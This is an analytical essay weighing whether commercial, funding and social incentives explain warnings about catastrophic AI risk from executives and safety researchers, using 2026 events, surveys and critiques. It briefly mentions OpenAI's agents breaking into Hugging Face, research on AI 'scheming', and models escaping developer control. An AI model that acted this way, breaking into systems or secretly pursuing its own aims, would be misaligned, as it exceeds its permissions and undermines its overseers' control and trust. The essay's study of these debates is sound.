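A panel study, which puts the same questions to the same people every year, would avoid most of these problems. The organisers would draw a few thousand names at random from conference papers and company staff lists, before anyone knew who would resign or change their mind. Each year they would ask for a private estimate of catastrophic risk, along with the person's employer, type of work, grants, and vested and unvested shares. A code would link each person's answers over time without revealing them to an employer. The organisers would also collect the same people's public statements and compare them with their private answers. The AI Impacts surveys include some of the right questions but don't track individuals from one survey to the next.

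A study of researchers who changed employer would need to compare them with similar researchers who stayed. Suppose that those who left companies raised their average estimate of AI risk from 6% to 10% over two years, while those who stayed went from 6% to 9% because everyone had seen the same new models. Leaving would then account for at most one percentage point of the rise, but without the comparison all four points could be attributed to losing a company salary.

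A researcher who becomes more worried about AI risk around the time of a resignation might not have been influenced by pay, because people who are growing more worried are more likely to leave. Hinton and Coxon both became concerned before they resigned. Surveying them only early in their jobs and again after they left would make their concern look like a result of resigning rather than the reason for it. Surveying researchers every year before they leave would help to show which came first.

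The best evidence would come from changes that researchers don't choose. One example is a company closing a whole team for lack of money, but a stock-market listing would be even more useful. Employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell their shares, and the date the ban ends doesn't depend on any one engineer's opinion of AI. If owning shares had made staff judge the evidence leniently, those with large holdings should become more worried in the years after they were free to sell, compared with recent recruits who held few shares. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list in 2026, so the chance to run this study may not last long, and the first survey would have to take place before staff sold their shares.

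Some participants would drop out of the study, and those who find the subject silly might drop out first. Company staff might also doubt that their answers were confidential. The study would reveal much more about money than about self-image, since a researcher who sells her shares still has the same life's work to defend.

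## Commercial motives attributed to people who warn of catastrophe

The heads of several AI companies say their own products might wipe out humanity. After Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown in September 2026, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) asked why three multibillionaires would agree that they were building something too dangerous. Critics mostly answer that warnings of danger advertise the product's power, that frightened governments write rules that shut out competitors, or that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now.

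These explanations attribute concern to incentives, and they need the same support as Yampolskiy's explanation of dismissal. Anyone who offers one must show that the company gives the warning because it profits from it, not just that it profits.

### Danger as an advertisement

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, set out the marketing explanation in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Fortune, 9 October 2026). In his account, when a company says that its AI could kill everyone, investors and customers conclude that the AI must be very capable, and therefore able to do everyday work such as answering emails. They then pay more for the company's shares and products, which gives it a reason to keep warning.

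The last step is weak. Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", but if nobody intends the extra sales, they are a side effect and can't explain why anyone gave the warning. A doctor who says a mole looks dangerous also earns a fee for removing it, but most doctors would give the same warning without the fee. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful and so encourages people to adopt them. This argument also describes an effect without showing that anyone intended it.

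If warnings of danger helped sell AI, investors should pay more for AI shares after a warning. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. This is weak evidence against the commercial explanation, because share prices fall for many reasons and Anthropic and OpenAI were still private companies.

In October Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus that a company must publish before listing its shares in the United States. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage the business. Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so they list every risk they can think of and leave out the benefits. But an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also considers AI systems going wrong a real investment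 risk that could bring legal liability, slow product launches and reduce trust among business customers.

A frightening product can also be harder to sell. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) mentions that the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted them after the company added safeguards. In June 2026, during a standoff between Anthropic and the administration, the US military announced that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have seen government intervention coming. The military may have been responding more to the standoff than to talk of extinction, so its decision is weak evidence of how ordinary customers react.

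The timing of the warnings fits the marketing explanation only in part. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, six months after signing the statement on extinction, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. By then Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI. Amodei's best-known essay of 2024 was about how good the world could become. If alarm attracted investors, it is strange that both men sounded less alarmed in this period. The warnings of 2026 fit the explanation better, since they came as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to list their shares, but they also came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

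Lansing suggests a more believable sales pitch, that talking openly about safety makes a company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. An insurer choosing between two chatbots might well prefer the one whose maker talks about safety. Anthropic, whose brand depends on safety, therefore has a real commercial reason to keep warning, though a company that can't plausibly present itself as more careful than its rivals has much less of one.

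### Fear as a way to shut out competitors

According to the regulatory capture explanation, a large company uses talk of extinction to frighten legislators into requiring licences, tests and audits. The company can afford these, but start-ups and open-source projects can't, so the company keeps its market.

Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, attributed commercial motives to people who warn of catastrophe when he spoke to VentureBeat the day after the extinction statement of May 2023. That autumn Andrew Ng told *The Australian Financial Review* that technology giants were amplifying the fear of extinction to bring in strict rules that would hold back smaller companies and open-source projects, according to DailyAI. On 31 October Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that at least one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based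 on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, said on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Each of these critics worked for, ran or invested in businesses that such rules might hurt.

Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rebutted the charge, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

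The theory of regulatory capture predicts that large companies will support rules that cost small rivals more than themselves. Their positions on bills mostly don't fit that prediction. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill aimed mainly at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Lansing says that Anthropic opposed it too, but this is true only of an earlier version. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. The following year Anthropic endorsed the weaker SB 53. That bill's heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but hardly any of the start-ups that Sacks accused Anthropic of harming.

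The best evidence for capture dates from May 2023, when Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license the most capable models. A licence is the kind of rule that protects established firms. Jernite pointed out that Altman was also threatening to leave the European Union if it overregulated his company. But Altman didn't mention the threat of extinction to Congress, according to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked about privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. This counts against the claim that he was using the fear of extinction to win a licensing law, because his testimony was where that fear would have been most useful.

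In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. (Lansing is shocked by the figure of 50 people, but SB 53 already uses it.)

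Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and that it could prevent stronger rules later. A bill this weak would be a poor way to shut out competitors. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was trying to limit regulation of itself. That is a commercial motive, but nearly the opposite of the one Sacks alleged. Warning lawmakers about extinction would also be a strange way to pursue it.

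The companies are also paying for opposite sides in elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals ahead of the 2026 midterms. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund that favours safeguards, while the OpenAI-linked Leading the Future spent on the other side (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Groups linked to Anthropic put about $10 million behind Alex Bores, a New York politician, who lost his primary after Leading the Future attacked him. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes such races as a contest between competing visions within the industry. Companies with a joint plan to capture regulation would hardly spend this much to defeat each other's candidates.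 (AI companies' spending on lobbyists also jumped in the third quarter of 2026, as POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports, but a total doesn't show what each of them asked for.)

One company could still pursue regulatory capture alone. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". If Anthropic already spends heavily on safety tests, a law requiring every company to run the same tests would cost it little and OpenAI a lot. This seems the most plausible version of the explanation, and it concerns large rivals, not start-ups. But Anthropic tells investors that the rules it supports could slow its own growth "relative to competitors". An outsider could check by estimating what each company would have to change to comply.

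Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more consolidated and less transparent. That could happen even if everyone who voiced the fear was sincere and wanted a different outcome.

### Distant danger as a distraction

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives the distraction explanation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025). He argues that company leaders talk about extinction, governments then set up task forces on imaginary future systems, and nobody attends to the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. In his view, this lets the companies continue profitable practices that hurt people now, and is "neither accidental nor benign". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly calls the existential-risk thesis mainly an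 "ideological distraction".

Lennard claims, more cautiously, that talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believe. She finds the timing suspicious because the September warnings came as Americans were organising against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But these facts also weaken her argument, since opposition to present harms was growing while the warnings were at their loudest.

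This explanation partly conflicts with regulatory capture. Sacks thinks warnings bring regulation, whereas O'Sullivan thinks they hold it off. A company might want strict rules for future models and none for its data centres, but the critics can't treat both new regulation and the lack of it as proof that the warnings were a ploy.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one step in O'Sullivan's argument. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they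 would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

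One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. The third experiment was larger, with 4,800 people, and found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi write in the abstract that extinction stories don't diminish people's worries, but their claim in the results section, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is more accurate.

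The experiments also tested for distraction in individuals, which some critics hadn't claimed. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told VentureBeat in 2023 that worry is "in infinite supply", whereas research funding and attention are limited. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a legislature with little time has to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings weigh against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

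O'Sullivan's evidence does concern institutions. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed its toughest duties on developers of very large models, and Britain's task force on frontier AI. But Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's article appeared, and O'Sullivan acknowledges that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. The shift in US research priorities in 2025, from misinformation towards control of AI, looks more like displacement, but the National Science Foundation cited freedom of speech, not the greater importance of extinction, as its reason for dropping misinformation.

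A better test would track how much time legislators spend on each subject. If extinction warnings distract them from surveillance and discrimination, hearings on those two subjects should become less frequent after a burst of warnings, relative to hearings on subjects unrelated to AI.

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander called all three explanations "clearly false". He argues first that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Most respondents were academics with no company shares to promote. Alexander also lists people who left the companies and kept warning, such as Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI in 2021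 to found a nonprofit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

Alexander's survey figures are strong evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the worry about catastrophe. In 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old and had nothing to sell, the median AI researcher already gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The equal medians from 2023 support the view that academics are as worried as people in industry as a whole, but the figures don't show that academics are exactly as worried as staff at the AI companies.

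Alexander gets one of his examples wrong. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, just after saying that Hinton quit a job at Google. Bengio fits the argument much better, while Hinton is better evidence that people keep warning after they leave such a company.

Alexander's second argument is that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long discussion about superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he feared that competing companies would neglect safety and hoped they could cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares add in their supplement that researchers with no corporate incentive were giving warnings before the companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed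 foolish.

Alexander also quotes *The New Yorker*'s account of a dispute inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who showed executives how the company might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition with its rivals. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, at least one senior executive saw no commercial use for the idea.

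A 2026 share listing can't have caused a belief held in 2013, so the early date is good evidence against the claim that Amodei is inventing the danger. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that investors backed founders whose sincere fears happened to make their products sound powerful. In that case the founders would be honest, but their warnings would be prominent partly because of the investors' money.

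### Whether warning is bad business

Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". But companies do adopt dumb strategies, so this argument is convincing only if warnings have visibly harmed the companies.

Plaintiffs in two 2026 lawsuits have used AI company leaders' public calls for caution against their companies. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other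 nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings as evidence, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

A company would not want its chief executive's warnings about its own product read out in court. But the suits came after most of the warnings, so they can't show that executives expected their words to be used against them when they spoke. Continuing to warn while the cases are open would be better evidence of sincerity. The subscribers' case also suggests another possible motive, because competitors who all agreed to slow down would save money on the race.

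Most other large firms played down the danger instead of warning about it, which suggests that warning was not good business. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Microsoft's Satya Nadella told *WIRED* he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and in *The New Yorker* Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai acknowledged that humanity might lose control of AI.

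In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz gives a motive for playing down the danger. Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, which LeCun also attended, hoping that Musk would tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Like Sacks, he evidently expected fear to lead to regulation, but he thought regulation would be bad for a large company.

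This counts heavily against the regulatory capture explanation, because firms with thousands of lawyers would cope with licensing better than anyone. It counts less against the marketing explanation, because Microsoft and Amazon had large profits from other products, whereas OpenAI had to persuade investors to pay for a system that didn't exist yet. All these remarks date from before 2025. Meta and Microsoft have since said that they intend to build superintelligence, so they now have more reason to make AI sound powerful.

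### Executives and the researchers they employ

Executives decide which bills a company supports, what it tells investors and which of its staff's warnings it publicises. Safety researchers usually don't make these decisions, so proof that Altman had asked for licences to keep out competitors would not show why someone on his staff fears losing control of a model.

Some of the industry's critics make the same distinction. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) thinks outsiders shouldn't take the alarm on trust, but says the company staff who voice it believe it and that this "isn't just marketing hype". Ng suspects large companies of exploiting fear but seems to have taken worried individuals at their word. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch, he describes seeking out people who feared extinction and asking them how it could happen.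 He complains there that such fears scare young people away from the field. Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that safety nonprofits depend on donors who believe in the danger, but he didn't question their sincerity, and he added that researchers like himself win grants by promising benefits.

O'Sullivan argues that safety teams, "often staffed by believers in existential risk", give companies moral cover for rapid development. His explanation depends on the researchers being sincere, because the cover would be much weaker if they were pretending. A company could have a commercial reason to hire such people and let them talk even if the researchers have no commercial reason for what they say.

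Researchers who own shares in an AI company gain if warnings raise its value, so they could have a commercial motive. But they have less control than an executive over whether the public hears their warnings as an advertisement or as a call for a ban. Emails in which a press office asked researchers to sound more frightened would be good evidence that the company was using them, and would also show whether the researchers went along with it. The lawsuits against the AI companies may reveal such emails.

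## Grants, jobs and community standing as motives for safety researchers' concern

A safety researcher at a nonprofit has no product to advertise and no competitors to shut out, so the commercial motives that critics attribute to chief executives hardly apply to her. But her salary, reputation and friendships may all depend on AI being dangerous. If she decided that it wasn't, she might have to find another job, and seeing her friends would be awkward.

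### Training, hiring and money

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an imaginary American computer science student who cares about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums where people debate humanity's future. As a result, she decides to spend her career reducing AI's risks. By the time she has a job at a company that builds language models and is reading safety papers on the same forums in her spare time, her friends, reading and career plan have all come from one community.

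Many AI safety students go through a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. After that, it helps to know people. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier". Researchers often publish on the forum LessWrong instead of in journals. To join its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, they must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough.

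Most of the nonprofits depend on donations from people with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, the best-known of these funders, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on the effects of advanced AI. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Other donors are growing. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its figure for 2024, and Macroscopic planned to give $100 million in 2026, according to the notes to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026. A researcher whom one donor turns down can therefore try another, but will have trouble finding one who dismisses the risk.

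Much more money may come from Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities for global health and animals also hope for some of the money. But many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

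A donor who got rich at Anthropic probably believes that AI is very dangerous and also that a careful company should build it. A nonprofit that hopes for a donation has a reason to agree with both beliefs. It might be as reluctant to conclude that Anthropic should stop building AI as to conclude that the danger is small.

### What doubt would cost

Suppose a researcher at one of these nonprofits comes to think that the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. She would have to accept that her work of the past few years achieved very little, and that her colleagues, some of whom may be her housemates, are wasting their time. Transformer describes a small community in the San Francisco Bay Area and London where researchers' friends, partners and funders work in the same handful of buildings.

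Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on an effective altruism forum, argues that pessimism can be a "convenient" belief for this reason. Good news about AI might mean that the writer's projects were less worthwhile, the community less effective and the whole worldview mistaken. Bengio's point about self-image applies in this direction too. (Violet Hour adds that this doesn't show pessimists to be worse reasoners than anyone else.)

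How much a safety researcher would lose by lowering her estimate of extinction risk from AI depends on how far she lowers it. If it dropped from 25% to 5%, she wouldn't need to change anything, because a 5% chance of human extinction is reason enough to work on preventing it, and her donors would surely agree. Her salary therefore gives her a strong motive not to conclude that the risk is negligible, but hardly any motive to prefer 25% to 5%.

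Her friends' opinions could still pull her estimate up. If she says 5% and they say 30%, she may worry about looking naive, and she may also reasonably suspect that they know something she doesn't. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety researchers to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to other people. The interviewer evidently thought deference was common enough to warn against.

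### How the community forms and checks its beliefs

Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that hold the AI safety community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They call the community an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and they argue that the activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that human-level AI is close makes a career in safety look urgent. Career advisers then bring in new people, who write papers, enter competitions and make forecasts of their own.

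*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and so risks becoming a monoculture in which nobody notices a shared mistake. It proposes that safety researchers document and publish their evidence so that outsiders can challenge it. Transformer quotes other researchers with a similar worry about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers reporting it, and that people who fear rogue AI may be too quick to see it. They compare this to research 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, where hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. They take scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

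Machine learning researchers in general, not just those working on safety, now avoid journals and post papers online before review because the field moves too fast to wait. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues shows how a belief could spread through this community without much scrutiny. It can't show that the belief in catastrophic risk spread this way, because it doesn't compare the community with any other or track what members thought before they joined. Physicists also trust people with good reputations and advise students to enter their field, as this community does.

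Ahmed, interviewed for Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, gives some evidence that people can take a movement's money or enjoy its community without fully sharing its beliefs. Some computer science professors took grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to get out of teaching for a term. They treated the money like any other grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. Other people told Ahmed that they didn't agree with everything effective altruists believed but really liked the community.

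Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked co-authors of the study why the work would still matter if the whole community had disappeared a year later, but the community grew. If donations were sustaining the belief in catastrophe, losing one of the richest donors should have weakened it. However, other funders carried on, and ChatGPT's release the same month gave people a new reason to worry about AI.

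The study's own setting was also fairly insular. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's papers, and one of the editors told Hendrix that the money behind AI safety promotes an "anti-human ideology".

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the AI safety field. Jessica Taylor had been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to work on the dangers of superhuman AI. In July 2019 she published "The AI Timelines Scam", an essay about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. She argued that people who predicted it would arrive soon attracted money and attention, and that experts who publicly criticised the hype met hostility from their peers.

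She also objected that some people who expected human-level AI soon wouldn't explain why in public, in case their reasons helped somebody build it. This secrecy matters for an incentive explanation because outsiders can't check an argument they haven't heard, and a weak one can survive for years among people who trust each other. But there can be honest reasons for secrecy too. A biologist who knew an easy way to make a weapon would be right not to correct an article that called it difficult. As a compromise, one reader suggested publishing the forecast and saying how much of it rested on private reasons.

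Scott Alexander objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a scam. He also thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates, which would have been easy in 2019. Another reader listed Hinton, Bengio and LeCun among the eminent researchers who said human-level AI was far off, and pointed out that many in the field feared it would lose funding if the excitement collapsed.

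Alexander added that most of the people he knew who expected AI to arrive soon were nonprofit employees, so technology companies' optimism could hardly explain their views. A third reader replied that nonprofits and universities have an even stronger motive than companies to call a new technology dangerous, because they sell advice and "this brings great opportunities and great risks" is a good way to advertise it. That is a fair point about think tanks, though they also need AI to stay important, which it would even if it were merely useful.

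Events since then have mostly contradicted Taylor's forecasts. About six years later, she agreed that she had underestimated AI progress, though she still rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion before 2037. The people she accused of bias may well have been biased, but they were more accurate than the respectable sceptics about how fast AI would improve. Their better forecasts don't show that they are also right about catastrophe.

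### Thorstad on money and exaggeration

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a charge that is harder to answer, because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or even especially biased. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics Part 1*, argues that effective altruist money distorts research in three ways:

- It buys prestige, for example through institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium.
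- It moves scholars onto subjects such as existential risk, by offering research-only posts to people who might have preferred to study something else.
- It tilts published opinion towards what funders believe, either because scholars want to please them or because funders reward work they already find convincing.

If funders reward work that convinces them, the literature as a whole may overstate the danger. This would be the "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described, with a philanthropist as the funder instead of a company.

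Thorstad argues separately that the conclusions are exaggerated. Thorstad's *Blog update* (2024) outlines a long series of posts, "Exaggerating the risks", which covers climate change, engineered pandemics and AI. The posts on AI examine a report on power-seeking machines by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six steps.

Estimates of that kind are easy to bias. Suppose an author gives each of six steps a probability of 60%. The product is about 5%. If she is slightly more worried and gives each step 70%, the product is about 12%, and at 50% it is under 2%. A reviewer would find any of these step probabilities reasonable. Motivated reasoning could therefore more than double the final estimate, or cut it by two thirds, without the author noticing.

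In his academic papers, Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. He also argues that theorems about power-seeking, such as the one by Alexander Turner and colleagues, don't show that real AI systems would try to disempower people. Safety researchers have to answer these as arguments about AI. If the arguments fail, there may be no exaggeration of the risk for funding to explain. Thorstad deserves credit for making these arguments separately from his argument about funding, since many people who write about motives don't show that the belief is wrong.

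### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

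In Grace's 2023 survey, the median machine learning researcher answered 5% to a similar question, though Grace asked only about AI and the summit question covered every cause. One summit attendee attributed most of the chance of extinction to things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Even so, the gap is probably too large for the wording to explain.

Selection alone could make safety researchers' estimates of AI risk higher than other people's, even if nobody changed their mind because of a grant or for any other reason. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 900 think the risk is 5% and 100 think it is 30%. People rarely devote their careers to a danger they consider fairly unlikely, so 1% of the first group go into safety work, compared with 20% of the second. The safety field then has nine people who say 5% and 20 who say 30%, so its median estimate is 30%, while the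 median among the other students is still 5%.

The summit added another round of selection. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, encouraged them to read memos by prominent figures and then reported that the attendees agreed with each other. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested.

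So the survey is very poor evidence either that safety leaders are biased or that the true risk is 25%. Some of the other answers are more informative about motives. Attendees leaned very slightly against putting more resources into preventing a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, the classic concern of their field. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed a lot more money, only 15% included technical safety research. Their memos broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people, not funding. None of this is what one would expect from people who adjust their opinions to attract grants for technical work. But the most popular areas were advocacy and policy, and some attendees may have worked in those.

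MATS could help to separate selection from the effects of joining. It turns away many applicants who are nearly as good as the ones it accepts. If researchers asked both groups for their estimates at the time of application and again two years later, they could see whether the people who got in became more worried than the people who just missed. (They might also have learned more about AI, so a difference wouldn't have to come from money or friends.)

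### Early believers, lower pay and paid critics

Defenders of safety researchers often point out that the field's founders were worried before anyone would pay them for it. Yudkowsky started MIRI about 25 years ago, and in 2003 Bostrom was writing about a machine that destroys everything to make paperclips. The Montreal professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered such ideas "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Nobody would have chosen this subject in 2003 for the salary or colleagues' respect.

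This is good evidence about the founders, but a student who applied to MATS in 2025 faced different incentives. Many of today's prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with their decision to join the field, and early believers went on to hire staff, train newcomers and advise donors. A belief that began without funding can attract it later, and the people hired will then mostly be those whom the early believers found sensible.

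Another defence is that many safety researchers could earn more by building AI. This is convincing for an engineer at a nonprofit, or for a doctoral student, whose stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. It is less convincing for a policy writer or a philosopher, whom frontier companies are less likely to hire. Ties to effective altruism may even make it harder to find work, since some members of the movement have heard of applicants missing out on AI policy jobs because of such ties.

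The defence mostly fails for safety researchers inside frontier companies, who receive shares like their colleagues. Pollard expects many Anthropic employees to become millionaires as they sell their shares. One summit attendee remarked that most safety fellowships work as internship programmes for these companies, so an ambitious student might now choose safety as a way in. Still, the companies pay researchers for their work, whatever they believe. A researcher who thought extinction very unlikely could do the same experiments for the same money, though she might find it harder to pass the interview.

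Funders have also paid for criticism of their own beliefs, and have been far more tolerant of it than the tobacco industry's research council was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a regular donor to AI safety, paid for Thorstad's paper on power-seeking theorems. Thorstad (2023) introduced his critical blog in *Blog update* while working at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which studies how to do the most good. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published a long article on how a few such funders dominate the field. Katja Grace, whose AI Impacts has taken money from effective altruist donors, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

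But people can pay for criticism without acting on it. A reader who admired Thorstad's papers complained in a comment on his 2024 update that the movement's leading organisations had briefly acknowledged the papers and then ignored them. Critics may also fear the consequences even when funders mean well. Two researchers who criticised the methods used to study existential risk considered publishing anonymously. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said he was sorry they had to worry about funding and offered to pay for more such criticism.

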